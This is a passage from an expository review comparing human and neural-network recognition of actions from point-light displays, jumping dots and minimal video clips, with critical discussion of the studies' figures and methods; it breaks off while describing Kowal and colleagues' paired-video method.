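A point-light display removes less from a video than moving noise does. It shows a person's joints as bright dots on a black background and leaves out the face, clothes, limbs, objects and surroundings. For *Visual perception of biological motion and a model for its analysis* (1973), Johansson attached small lights to actors' main joints and filmed them moving in the dark. Each film showed only about a dozen dots, yet viewers reported vivid impressions of human figures. The effect depends on motion. In an online demonstration called *Biological Motion*, the dots in a still frame form no recognisable figure, but one appears as soon as they move.

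People need no practice to recognize actions from the dots. *Exploring biological motion perception in two-stream convolutional neural networks* (Peng, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments in which viewers also identified the actor's gender, emotions or even identity.

### Moving dots or a series of postures

Viewers might recognise a point-light walker from local motion, such as the back-and-forth swing of a dot on the ankle, or from the series of postures that the dots mark in each frame. Early researchers favoured local motion. Peng and colleagues cite one finding against this view, that patients with damage to MT, the motion region that the motion energy model imitates, could still recognise point-light actions.

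In 2002, Beintema and Lappe tried to remove the local motion. They placed dots at random points along the limbs, between the joints, and moved each dot to another random point on the limb in every frame. No dot followed a fixed point on the body, but together the dots still showed where the limbs were. People could still tell whether the figure was walking left or right. They did better with more dots, but no better when each dot stayed at its point on the limb for several frames, even though this restores some local motion. In 2006, Lange and Lappe explained such results with a model that matches the dots to stored templates of body postures.

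Casile and Giese had objected in 2005 that these jumping dots still contain a good deal of horizontal motion, which could reveal the walking direction. A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how it could survive. Let $\mathbf{a}_t$ be the position of the knee in frame $t$, $\mathbf{b}_t$ the position of the ankle, and $u_t$ a random number between 0 and 1. The dot on the shin is then at

$$\mathbf{p}_t=\mathbf{a}_t+u_t(\mathbf{b}_t-\mathbf{a}_t)$$

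Suppose the shin is vertical, 30 pixels long, and moves two pixels to the right per frame. The dot's displacement is

$$\mathbf{p}_{t+1}-\mathbf{p}_t=\bigl(2,\;30(u_{t+1}-u_t)\bigr)$$

Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the dot jumps about ten pixels up or down, five times as far as the leg moves. It still moves exactly two pixels to the right. If the shin tilts by 30 degrees, the jumps also shift the dot about five pixels sideways, but these shifts are to the left as often as to the right and cancel out over many dots and frames. A viewer who averages horizontal motion could therefore detect the swing of the legs.

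A network that succeeds on point-light displays may likewise have used the sequence of poses. It may not depend on the order of the frames, because the dots mark the joints and each frame therefore shows some of the pose, unlike a single frame of moving noise.

### A two-stream network compared with people

Peng and colleagues trained a two-stream network on ordinary videos of seven actors performing 15 everyday activities, such as eating, phoning and walking a dog. They then tested it on displays of 13 dots generated from motion-capture recordings of the same kinds of action. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

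| Network | Ordinary videos | Dots, after training on ordinary videos | Dots, after further training on stick figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame branch | 85% | 8% | 24% |
| Flow branch | 70% | 18% | 42% |
| Both combined | 87% | 16% | 23% |

In the zero-shot test, the frame branch was close to chance and the flow branch only somewhat better. The researchers then trained the networks further on stick figures, which join the dots with lines. All three networks learned to label stick figures with at least 98% accuracy, but they were much less accurate on the dots alone.

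Even the 42% is probably too high, because the network had been trained on stick-figure versions of nearly every test movement. The stick figures came from 1,967 recorded actions, each shown from seven viewpoints, and 80% of the resulting videos went into training. The dot test used the same 1,967 recordings, shown from the front.

The combined network did worse on point-light displays than its flow branch alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that it gave frames too much weight relative to flow. That weighting makes sense for ordinary videos, where the frame branch was more accurate, but the network couldn't adjust it when the frames became nearly useless. A network can contain a branch that gets useful information from motion and still classify actions mostly by appearance.

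After further training on intact point-light walkers, all three networks could tell left from right more than 95% of the time. Peng and colleagues then tested them on Beintema and Lappe's jumping dots, using the same 16 combinations of dot number and lifetime. The flow branch's accuracy rose and fell much as people's had, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for the frame branch and 0.69 for the combined network. So a network that receives only optical flow can roughly reproduce results that researchers had taken as evidence that people rely on postures. But the match doesn't show that people rely on local motion, because a flow picture also shows where the dots are. Unlike people, the flow branch also did worse with eight dots when they stayed in place for longer.

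Scrambled dots gave the opposite result. Each dot keeps its own movement but starts from a random place, so the dots no longer form a body. Troje and Westhoff had found that people could still judge the walking direction, and did so better when the display was upright. This suggests that people also use local motion, perhaps that of the feet, although Lu found that people could not judge direction without the body's structure. All three networks performed at chance on the scrambled displays. Peng and colleagues suggest that the networks lack a specialised detector for such local movements, but also that the flow algorithm may have blurred the fast-moving feet.

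In the last simulation by Peng and colleagues, the networks learned which way a stick figure faces from examples of forward walking. The flow branch was right 97% of the time on forward walking, 80% on a moonwalk, in which the body slides backward, and 63% on walking in place. They infer that this branch probably relied on the direction in which the body travels, but a network that did so should get most moonwalks wrong. The frame branch, which takes single images as input and so cannot detect travel, also fell from 91% on forward walking to 60% on walking in place. A more likely cause of the drop is something unfamiliar about the frames, such as the figure's position in the image.

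### Dots in 24 conditions

In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) tested more networks and more kinds of display. They used 9,492 clips of ten actions, including sitting down, kicking and circling the arms. They chose these actions because objects and scenery give little clue to which one is being performed. They trained networks on 70% of the clips as ordinary videos. For the rest, a program detected the joints and drew them as white dots.

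Their 62,656 test videos fall into 24 conditions. That total is 22 times 2,848, the number of clips left for testing, so it consists of many versions of the same clips. Five conditions use ordinary colour videos. The other 19 use dots and vary them in several ways:

- The number of dots ranges from 26, with eight on the feet and several on the face, to five, on the nose, hands and ankles. The six-dot version adds the abdomen.
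- The frames run forwards, backwards or in random order.
- The clip contains all 32 frames, or only four or three of them spread over its length.
- The camera films from the front, at 45 degrees or from the side.
- In the jumping-dot displays, four or eight dots sit at random points on the limbs and stay there for one, two or four frames.

The human scores come from 88 online participants, who saw each video once and chose one of the ten actions. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The existing networks in the table were all pretrained on Kinetics and then trained on the ordinary clips. None had trained on dots, so this is a zero-shot test. MP is the Motion Perceiver, Han and colleagues' own model.

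| Condition | People | MP | SlowFast | MViT | X3D | I3D | R(2+1)D | ResNet3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Ordinary, reversed | 61.8% | 62.3% | 62.2% | 68.2% | 66.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary, shuffled | 76.0% | 61.3% | 22.7% | 51.7% | 41.5% | 41.6% | 38.8% | 53.1% |
| 26 dots | 92.5% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 76.9% | 67.2% | 75.4% | 33.4% | 28.0% |
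| 6 dots | 86.3% | 69.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 48.4% | 28.4% | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| 5 dots | 86.2% | 65.5% | 51.2% | 47.9% | 40.4% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| 6 dots, reversed | 56.7% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.4% | 31.0% | 23.5% | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| 6 dots, shuffled | 47.8% | 32.7% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 26.7% |
| 6 dots, 3 frames | 55.7% | 43.7% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 18.2% | 16.2% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
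| 8 jumping dots, 1 frame each | 80.3% | 49.7% | 20.3% | 15.1% | 19.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% | 15.6% |
| 8 jumping dots, 4 frames each | 74.5% | 50.5% | 21.3% | 46.6% | 26.2% | 39.0% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| 4 jumping dots, 1 frame each | 56.3% | 32.8% | 19.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 10.5% | 13.0% |

In many conditions, existing models performed only slightly above chance, which is how Han and colleagues describe their performance overall. But SlowFast, MViT and I3D labelled at least three quarters of the 26-dot videos correctly. With six dots instead of 26, I3D's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points and people's by only six. The six-dot videos keep the dots on the hands and ankles, which move the most in many actions, but lose the ones that fill in the body's shape. I3D may therefore have relied on that shape, though the six-dot videos also contain less motion.

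With jumping dots, however, MViT scored 15.1% when every dot jumped in every frame and 46.6% when each dot stayed at its point on the limb for four frames. People did slightly worse with the longer-lived dots. MViT evidently needs some continuity between frames that people can do without. It may have used the local motion, or the constant flicker may have disrupted it, as probably happened with the sparse dots in the previous section.

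People can recognise actions from dots without much motion. They labelled 47.8% of the six-dot videos correctly when the frames were in random order, nearly five times chance, and 55.7% from only three frames. Some poses, or sets of poses, must therefore be enough to identify the action. But people labelled 86.3% correctly with all frames in order, so order or continuity also helped a great deal.

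A reversed clip of somebody sitting down looks like somebody standing up, and both actions are among the ten labels. People scored 61.8% on reversed ordinary videos, which suggests that such a clip was still labelled "sit down". If so, networks lost points for following the direction of movement, and R(2+1)D's score of 76.2% suggests that it is insensitive to direction.

### How the Motion Perceiver works

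The Motion Perceiver measures how patches of the picture move, not single pixels. DINO, an image model trained on still photographs, first describes every patch in every frame. For a patch $i$ in a chosen reference frame, the program then searches another frame $m$ for patches with a similar description and averages their positions:

$$\mathbf{g}_i(m)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

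Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the position of patch $j$ in frame $m$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two descriptions. Han and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001, so a patch with a similarity of 0.90 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with 0.89. In effect, the program picks the best match. The flow is the change in position from one frame to the next, $\mathbf{g}_i(m+1)-\mathbf{g}_i(m)$. If the best match is in column 3 and then in column 4, the patch has moved one column to the right. The program treats movements shorter than 0.2 as zero and repeats the procedure with each frame as the reference.

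The flow then goes through two pathways. One contains six "flow snapshot neurons", each storing a typical course of movement through the whole clip. A clip of 32 frames has 31 steps, each with a horizontal and a vertical part, so each stored pattern has 62 numbers. During training, the six neurons compete for the patches, which pushes them to store different patterns. The program passes on only how similar each patch's movement is to each of the six stored patterns, at four time scales, the coarsest of which uses every eighth frame.

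The other pathway adds up how far each patch moves right, left, up and down, and by design it ignores the order of the frames. Han and colleagues call its units "motion invariant neurons". This pathway makes the model more robust to shuffling, and without it, accuracy on shuffled ordinary videos dropped from 61.3% to 38.0%. A final layer combines the two pathways and picks the action.

The table shows how performance changed when the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time and retrained the model.

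| Version | Ordinary video | 6 dots | 8 jumping dots, 1 frame each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.5% | 69.0% | 49.7% |
| No motion invariant neurons | 93.5% | 64.5% | 49.2% |
| No pathway with snapshot neurons | 86.2% | 42.5% | 25.9% |
| Patch flow without the six stored patterns | 96.8% | 54.7% | 35.4% |
| ResNet50 in place of DINO's transformer | 80.4% | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Pixel flow in place of patch flow | 68.8% | 12.6% | 9.4% |

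How the model measures flow matters more than how it uses that flow afterwards. With ordinary optical flow, shrunk to the size of the patches, the model was barely above chance on dots. Six existing networks given pixel flow all scored above 98% on ordinary videos, but on displays of six dots, five of them scored about 10% and MViT scored 30.8%. SlowFast had scored 55.7% on the same displays when given plain frames. The networks probably failed with pixel flow because the flow of six isolated dots looks too different from the flow of whole arms and legs.

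Han and colleagues say that their model relies on motion alone. Its later stages receive only displacements, but the model finds these by comparing what patches look like, much like the optical flow models that Tangemann and colleagues tested. Because DINO is a transformer, its description of one patch can depend on the rest of the picture. A dot's description may therefore reflect where the other dots are, and the resulting flow could contain information about posture. The model's score of 49.7% on dots that jump in every frame suggests that it does more than follow individual dots. Han and colleagues conclude that both people and their model pick up changes in posture as well as local motion.

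The claimed improvement of up to 29% is a difference of 29.39 percentage points in a single condition. The Motion Perceiver scored 49.68% on eight dots that jump in every frame, while SlowFast, the best of the six existing networks in that condition, scored 20.29%. Across the 19 dot conditions, the Motion Perceiver's lead over the best existing network in each averages about ten points. At least two of the existing networks did better than the Motion Perceiver with 26, 18 or 14 dots.

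Some of the smaller leads may also depend on details of training. A larger version of SlowFast scored 39.4% on six dots, 16 points less than the standard version. That gap is wider than the 13 points between the Motion Perceiver and the standard SlowFast. The larger version scored slightly higher than the standard one on ordinary videos, at 99.3%, so accuracy on ordinary videos gives almost no indication of how a network will do on dots.

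The model's accuracy on six dots depended heavily on its settings. When $\tau$ was 0.01 instead of 0.001, it fell from 69.0% to 22.2%, while accuracy on ordinary videos rose by 0.4 points. Removing the threshold for small movements lowered accuracy on six dots to 42.4%, again with no loss on ordinary videos. Results on ordinary videos therefore gave no reason to prefer the final settings. If results on dots guided the choice, the test was not fully zero-shot, even though the model was not trained on dot videos.

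The Motion Perceiver also did much worse on a longer list of actions. When Han and colleagues trained it on ordinary videos of 60 actions, it labelled 20.4% of the six-dot versions correctly. The existing networks scored between 2.0% and 6.9%, and guessing would give 1.7%. Training on the dots themselves removes most of the difficulty. A copy of the Motion Perceiver trained on six-dot videos of the original ten actions scored 95% on such videos, nine points more than people who had not practised.

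E2S-X3D scored well above chance on dense noise without training on it, but only 10.2% on displays of six dots, which is no better than guessing. A network's success on one kind of motion-only display is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on another.

### Point-light displays for multimodal language models

*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) introduces ActPLD, a test built from 228 motion-capture recordings. Of these, 158 show one person doing something such as dancing, sweeping the floor or jumping jacks, and 70 show social interactions such as a high five. The models had to choose either the right action or the right intention from three options, so random guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

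| Model | One person: action | One person: intention | Interaction: action | Interaction: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 36.7% | 41.4% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 44.3% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.1% | 36.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 34.8% | 37.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.7% | 45.6% | 27.1% | 34.3% |

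Two people scored 93.3% on the single figures and about as well on the interactions. This shows that the task is possible, but two participants are too few to measure human ability precisely.

Kadambi and colleagues report that all the models scored above chance, but several scores in the table are below it. A model that guesses will usually score between 26% and 41% on 158 questions, and between 22% and 44% on 70. Four of the 24 scores lie above these ranges, which is more than luck would normally produce, so some models probably got a little information from the dots. The differences between models, however, mean very little.

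The models also described what they saw in their own words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each description matched the action. Scores ranged from 25.7% to 56.1%. Gemini got the highest scores on interactions, perhaps partly because it was grading its own answers. Kadambi and colleagues average the scores over both kinds of question, but these averages are hard to interpret because the 33.3% chance level doesn't apply to free descriptions.

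The biggest weakness is that the researchers gave the models only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each recording, at 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames per second, this would be about a quarter of a second, less than one step of a normal walk. Gemini received the frames as a single picture, arranged in a grid. Neighbouring frames of a slow action show nearly the same posture, so the models had little motion to use and few postures to compare. If the two people watched the whole recordings, they had a much easier task.

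Kadambi and colleagues see the results as evidence of fundamental gaps in how such models process actions. The scores are consistent with that, but the eight-frame input could also explain them. Giving the models eight frames spread over the whole recording would help distinguish these explanations, since Han and colleagues' participants recognised more than half of the six-dot clips from just three well-spaced frames.

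Newer models have not clearly done better. Some puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' CAPTCHA show human actions as a few moving points, but the agents that failed it saw only single screenshots. Neither that test nor ActPLD shows how well a multimodal model would recognise a plain point-light display if given enough frames.

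## Tests with the smallest clips that people can still recognise

People can recognise an action from motion alone in point-light displays, and from appearance alone in many photographs. A minimal video is a tiny clip that most people can recognise, but not after any further small cut in space or time. It contains so little motion and appearance information that people need both to recognise it.

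The idea comes from a 2016 study of still images, in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution in steps of 20% until people could no longer name the object. The last version that people still recognised is called a minimal image. Reducing it slightly further can make recognition drop sharply, although the two versions look much alike. What was lost must have mattered to viewers, so comparing the two versions reveals which features they were using.

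### The search for minimal videos

Ben-Yosef and colleagues extended the method to video. They started with 18 clips from UCF101 in which people do something with an object, such as rowing, typing or playing the violin. From each clip they took two to five frames, about half a second apart, and cropped the same 50 × 50 pixel region from each in greyscale. They chose the frames so that viewers could recognise the person, the object and the interaction in each frame. They played the frames in a loop at two per second, the rate at which people recognised the most.

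At each step, a program made several reduced versions of the current clip. Four were cropped, each towards one corner, a fifth had its resolution lowered by 20%, and each of the others left out one frame. Thirty online workers described each version in their own words. If more than half named both the object and the action, the search continued from that version. The search stopped when people recognised a clip but none of its reduced versions. Nobody saw two versions of the same action, because someone who has just seen a violin will recognise it more easily in a worse clip. The experiments therefore needed about 4,000 people.

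In the "mopping" example, 69% of viewers recognised the minimal video, which alternates between two frames. Only 3% recognised the action from the first frame alone and 6% from the second. The two frames look very similar, so most of the loss must come from the missing motion. But motion alone wasn't enough. Cropping the clip at a corner removed hardly any movement, yet recognition fell to between 16% and 37%. Lowering the resolution reduced it to 3%.

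The search produced 20 minimal videos, each with two grey frames that measured 20 × 20 pixels on average, or roughly 800 pixels per video. The original colour clips averaged 175 frames of 320 × 240 pixels, or more than 13 million pixels per clip.

| Version | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Original UCF101 clip | 94% |
| One step before the minimal video | 81% |
| Minimal video | 71% |
| After a further spatial cut | 28% |
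| After removing one frame | 16% |
| Both frames side by side, without motion | 27% |
| The better of the two single frames | 21% |

Ben-Yosef and colleagues report that the drop in recognition from the minimal video to its reduced versions is statistically highly significant. That result is almost guaranteed, since by definition a minimal video scores above 50% and its reduced versions do not. The size of the drop is more informative. One further cut in space lowered recognition by 43 points on average, whereas the previous step had lowered it by only ten. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the ten-point drop comes from a cut that left the video recognisable, and other cuts at the same stage may have lowered recognition much more.

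The side-by-side condition tests whether viewers need only the extra pixels of the second frame. Viewers who saw both frames at once scored 27%, which is not significantly better than the 21% for the better single frame. Recognition therefore rose to 71% because viewers saw one frame replace the other.

A loop of two alternating frames is the same when played backwards, so this does not mean that viewers used the order of events. Minimal videos therefore cannot test whether a person or a network can tell opening from closing. The alternation probably helps viewers see form from motion, because the arm and the mop jump back and forth while the wall stays still.

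### Pixels in exchange for frames

More pixels can make up for a missing frame. In the violin example, people could not recognise a single frame of 14 × 14 pixels but could recognise one of 20 × 20. That larger frame has 400 pixels, about as many as the 392 in the minimal video's two 14 × 14 frames. Ben-Yosef and colleagues tested six such cases, and none needed a bigger enlargement than the violin. The largest improvements in recognition averaged 66 percentage points.

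Conversely, when cropping had made a clip unrecognisable, adding one frame brought recognition back above 50%. The largest improvements in the six cases tested averaged 59 percentage points.

Recognition of the violinist seems to depend on the right elbow. People recognised stills that showed the whole elbow but not stills that showed only part of it, even though the head and bow were fully visible. When the partly visible elbow moved, they succeeded again. A pose cue and a motion cue could therefore substitute for each other, and the same viewer would rely on motion in one crop but not in a slightly larger one. How much people rely on motion depends on what else the picture shows, so there is no single human level to compare a network against.

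### Naming the parts

Ben-Yosef and colleagues suspected that people who recognise the action in a minimal video also work out what each part of the picture is. They tested this on five of the minimal videos by asking viewers to name a part marked with an arrow or an outline. On average across 31 parts, 77% of viewers named the part correctly.

Viewers found the parts much harder to name in the reduced versions. Recognition fell by 41 percentage points after a spatial cut and by 29 after a temporal one. In "mopping", 75% of viewers identified the arm in the minimal video, but only 48% and 38% did in two reduced versions. The stick of the mop was identified by 52% in the minimal video and by 0% and 19% in the reduced versions. Objects were affected more than body parts. In reduced versions of the violin clip, people could often still find the arm and the head, but not the violin or the bow.

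Ben-Yosef and colleagues conclude that recognising an action goes together with fully interpreting the scene, and that networks lack this interpretation because they only assign a label. They suggest models that first gather simple features and then check specific relations between parts, such as whether one part contains another. The results fit that proposal, but they don't show whether viewers identify the parts or the action first. Viewers might identify the stick and infer mopping, or recognise mopping and infer that the blurred line in front of the person is a stick. The percentages also describe groups of viewers, so they don't show that the viewers who recognised the action were the ones who could name its parts.

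### Networks without special training

The first network test used models trained only on ordinary videos. Two 3D convolutional networks, trained on Kinetics and then UCF101, labelled the 20 minimal videos. The smaller one got none right and the larger one got one. The correct label was among the smaller network's top five guesses for two videos and among the larger network's for four. Five random guesses from the 101 labels would include the correct one for about one of the 20 videos. A two-stream network and a network with an LSTM did no better.

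People had no training on minimal videos either, and 71% of them succeeded. The difference is large, but a pair of grey pictures with 400 pixels each was unfamiliar to these networks in almost every respect. The networks may have failed to combine spatial and temporal cues, as Ben-Yosef and colleagues suggest, or they may be bad at recognising tiny pictures. The 50 × 50 starting clips could help separate the two explanations. People can recognise the action from any single frame of these clips, so a network that also fails on them has a problem unrelated to combining cues.

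### A network trained to recognise rowing

Training a network further on tiny clips removes much of their unfamiliarity. Ben-Yosef and colleagues took C3D, already trained on sports clips, and trained it to decide whether a tiny clip showed rowing. The training set contained 25 rowing clips that people could recognise, all similar to one minimal video, and 10,000 clips of other actions at the same size. They duplicated the rowing clips until both kinds were about equally common. They did not add flipped or rotated copies, a standard way to enlarge a training set, because people often cannot recognise a minimal clip after such a change.

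The network ranked ten new rowing clips among 5,000 others with an average precision of 0.94 out of 1. The experimenters then collected 30 clips that the network had misclassified as rowing (hard negatives). People mistook none of these for rowing, so they had an average precision of 1, compared with 0.18 for the network.

The score of 0.18 makes the network look worse than it is, because the test was made up of the network's own errors. Any imperfect classifier would score low on such a test, and so would people if the clips were ones that they mistake for rowing. With ten rowing clips and 30 others, the lowest possible average precision is about 0.15, which a network gets if it ranks all the rowing clips last. However, people made none of the network's errors, which means that the two were not using the same cues.

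For comparison, Ben-Yosef and colleagues tested VGG19, an image network without access to motion. It scored each frame separately and kept the higher score. Its average precision on hard negatives was 0.64, and they infer that it was closer to people than C3D was. But they tested each network on a different set of 30 clips, chosen from that network's own errors, so the two scores do not show which network is better.

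The last test compared minimal videos with their reduced versions. People recognised 78% of the rowing minimal videos, so the experimenters set each network's threshold to accept the same share. They then measured the share of reduced versions that each network still accepted. The recall gap is the difference between the two shares.

| Recall gap | People | C3D | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a spatial cut | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
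| After a temporal cut | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These are the values in the paper's text and methods. Its summary table has the labels of the two rows swapped.

After a spatial cut, C3D still accepted about 76% of the clips, while people recognised only about 15%, so C3D evidently did not need the details that people needed. But accepting a cropped clip of somebody rowing is correct, because the clip still shows rowing, and C3D had never been trained to reject such clips. It may have found a cue that people overlook. It may also accept anything that looks vaguely like rowing, and the results on hard negatives suggest that this is at least part of the explanation.

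After a temporal cut, people saw one still frame, but C3D received that frame paired with a frame of noise, because it rejects any clip without movement. The rowing clips it was trained on contained nothing that looked like noise, so it could have rejected the test clips for that reason alone. Although C3D seems to behave much like people after a temporal cut, the gap of 0.78 is therefore no evidence that it recognised the movement of rowing.

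VGG19 has a gap of 0.37 even though it cannot respond to motion. Its score for a clip is the higher of the two frame scores, so a clip that loses its better frame may fall below the threshold. Part of the gap after a temporal cut can therefore come from losing a frame's appearance rather than from losing motion. For people, the side-by-side condition suggests that this part is small, but these results include no such control for C3D.

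These experiments establish more about people than about networks. All the networks tested date from before 2020, and the results after further training come from one action seen from one angle. The test set was also small. It contained ten minimal videos of rowing according to the full paper, but *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?*, a shorter account by Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021), gives the number as 20.

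### Minimal clips from head-mounted cameras

In *Seeing Just Enough*, Rybansky, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on a larger scale with first-person videos. They used EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a dataset of kitchen activities filmed with head-mounted cameras. The videos show little besides hands, arms and nearby objects, and the picture moves whenever the head does.

The researchers selected 36 videos for which viewers largely agreed on the action. A video network called MOFO had labelled 18 of them correctly and with high confidence. For the other 18, the dataset's label was not among the network's top five predictions. The 36 videos came from a set of 237, in which people did not find the videos the network got wrong significantly harder to recognise than those it got right. Some of the network's failures may be due to poor labels in the dataset, where one video of somebody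 washing a bowl is labelled "turn-off tap". Viewers' own descriptions matched the dataset's label for 67% of the videos that the network got right, but only 57% of those it got wrong.

Rybansky and colleagues searched for minimal clips using only corner crops. The first crop removed 40% of the frame, and each later one removed 30% of what was left. Twenty people typed a short description of each crop, and a program based on language models compared their answers with the description that viewers of the whole video had agreed on. With 3,800 participants, the search found 474 minimal clips, which covered 3.6% of the original frame on average.

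These clips are minimal in a weaker sense than those of Ben-Yosef and colleagues. The average clip has about 10,200 pixels per frame, some 25 times as many as a 20 × 20 picture, and keeps all its frames, often more than 100. Nobody lowered the resolution or removed frames to test whether people could still recognise the clips.

People also did not see every crop, and 2,393 of the 5,077 crops that count as unrecognisable have no measured accuracy. The researchers assumed, for example, that a crop fails if it lies entirely inside another crop that failed. This assumption saved many trials and is usually safe, but it does not hold when a tighter crop helps by removing clutter.

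To find out what people needed, Rybansky and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the minimal clips from unrecognisable crops of similar size. Its inputs included how much of the hand, the handled object and movement each crop contained. It was right 63% of the time for the videos that MOFO had labelled correctly and 60% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The handled object and the strength of edges in different directions were reliably useful. The hand and the amount of movement were not, although the group had expected both to matter. The classifier was too weak to settle what people use, and it took into account how much movement a crop contained, not whether that movement was informative. Still, the result suggests that people also depend on appearance cues.

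A second experiment, with 560 new participants, tested the effect of time directly by dividing each minimal clip into five blocks of consecutive frames and rearranging them so that no block kept its old neighbours. Of the 474 rearranged clips, 345 (73%) were no longer recognisable.

Some of those failures are probably due to chance. The minimal clips of people putting something down, for instance, had an average recognition rate of only 59%. If a clip's true rate is 59%, there is more than a one in four chance that at most ten of 20 new viewers will recognise it, even unscrambled. The published description of the procedure includes no second test of the unscrambled clips, which would show how often this happened. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the average drop of about 25 points.

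Cropping the clips further lowered people's recognition by about 37 points, more than scrambling the blocks did. In the minimal videos from UCF101, removing a frame lowered recognition more than a spatial cut did. The two results are compatible because the temporal manipulations differ. Removing one of two frames removes all motion, whereas scrambling five blocks, each nearly half a second long, leaves the movement within each block intact and disturbs only the longer sequence.

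### A newer network on the same clips

The same group then gave these clips to Side4Video, a network that adds a small trainable part to a fixed image encoder to handle space and time. It was trained on 67,179 clips from the same dataset and takes eight frames per clip. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of people who recognised a clip with the network's confidence in the correct verb. On average, the network's confidence rose by just under four points after a further crop, and by about as much after scrambling.

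The averages hide large differences between actions. The table shows how many points people and the network lost, with a minus sign where they improved.

| Action | People, after a crop | People, after scrambling | Network, after a crop | Network, after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 39.0 | 26.7 | 15.1 | 15.5 |
| Open | 38.1 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Turn on | 31.1 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 18.8 |
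| Put | 35.5 | 24.2 | −1.1 | 10.1 |
| Close | 42.9 | 32.4 | −2.3 | 3.6 |
| Wash | 31.6 | 14.4 | 3.1 | −7.5 |
| Peel | 38.2 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The network uses the order of events to recognise some verbs, although Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues infer that it is largely insensitive to order. Scrambling lowered the network's score more than people's for "turn on", and lowered it by about 15 points for "take" and "open". These losses must come mostly from the changed order, because the network takes only eight frames. Each of the five blocks supplies just one or two of them, so there was little continuous movement for scrambling to disrupt.

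The values near zero may mean very little. If the network already has almost no confidence in "peel", no cut can lower it by 30 points. People's recognition rates can drop much more, because the researchers chose minimal clips that more than 50% of people recognise. A network that had already failed on the minimal clip could therefore get the same near-zero values as one that degrades gracefully.

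The result also depends on the measure. *Human vs. Machine Minds* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2025) was the group's first comparison of the same network with people. It measured the gap as the difference between the share of minimal clips and the share of cropped clips that exceeded a confidence threshold, much as in the rowing test. By that measure, the network improved after a crop by 19 points on the easier videos of "take" and by nine on the harder ones. The later measure averages the change in confidence over only the minimal clips that exceed the threshold, and it shows a loss of 15 points instead. Clips selected for high confidence tend to lose some of it after any change, so the choice of clips can affect even whether the network appears to improve or get worse.

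Stronger evidence comes from checking what was visible when the network changed its answer. In one video of somebody putting something down, a crop kept most of the hand and the object but removed 96% of the other objects in the scene. People still recognised the action, but the network switched to "close". The network correctly answered "put" for a different crop of the same video, which kept 79% of the surrounding objects but only 3% of the handled object and less than 1% of the hand. One such correct answer is weak evidence, though, because "put" may be a default answer for kitchen scenes.

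Across all crops, the network switched from a right verb to a wrong one 866 times and from a wrong verb to a right one 257 times. The handled object lost almost the same share of its original visible area in both cases, 14.4% when the network switched to a wrong verb and 13.7% when it switched to a right one. When people began to fail, the crop had removed 24% of the object. The surrounding objects made slightly more difference to the network, losing 9.7% of their area when it became wrong and 5.9% when it became right. Both findings suggest that the network relied more on the kitchen and less on the handled object than people did, but the difference of four percentage points for surrounding objects is only modest evidence.

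Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues also divided the actions into those that depend strongly on time, such as opening and pouring, and those that depend on it less (washing, cutting and peeling). The network's confidence rose after scrambling in 26% of the first group and 60% of the second. For people, the figures were 5% and 12%. When the researchers counted each of the 36 source videos once, the difference between the groups remained significant for the network but not for people. However, they had formed the groups after seeing how scrambling affected each action, so the difference partly reflects how the groups were chosen. New videos of the same verbs would test it properly, as would other kinds of network, since these experiments compared people with only one.

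## What the networks' internal features encode

A network that mislabels a video may still contain the information it needed to label it correctly. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, for example, one branch of a two-stream network got useful information from moving dots, but the combined network gave that branch too little weight. To find such information, researchers have to measure the responses inside a network, usually one unit at a time. A unit is one channel of a layer, meaning one learned feature that the layer computes at every position in the clip.

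### Pairs of videos that share one kind of cue

Kowal and colleagues sorted units by what makes their responses change. Their method has four steps.

1. A program redraws a clip in two visual styles, which changes its colours, brightness and texture but leaves the movement as it was. The two versions form a dynamic pair, because they share only their dynamic content.
2. For a static pair, the program keeps the style and shuffles the frames. The two versions contain the same pictures in a different order.
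3. A trained network processes both videos of each pair. The researchers average each unit's response over the whole clip, which leaves one number per unit and video.
4. For each unit, they calculate how closely the two numbers agree across all pairs of the same kind.

If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are a unit's responses to the first and second video of each pair, the measure of agreement is the correlation

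$$s=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_1,z_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_2)}}$$

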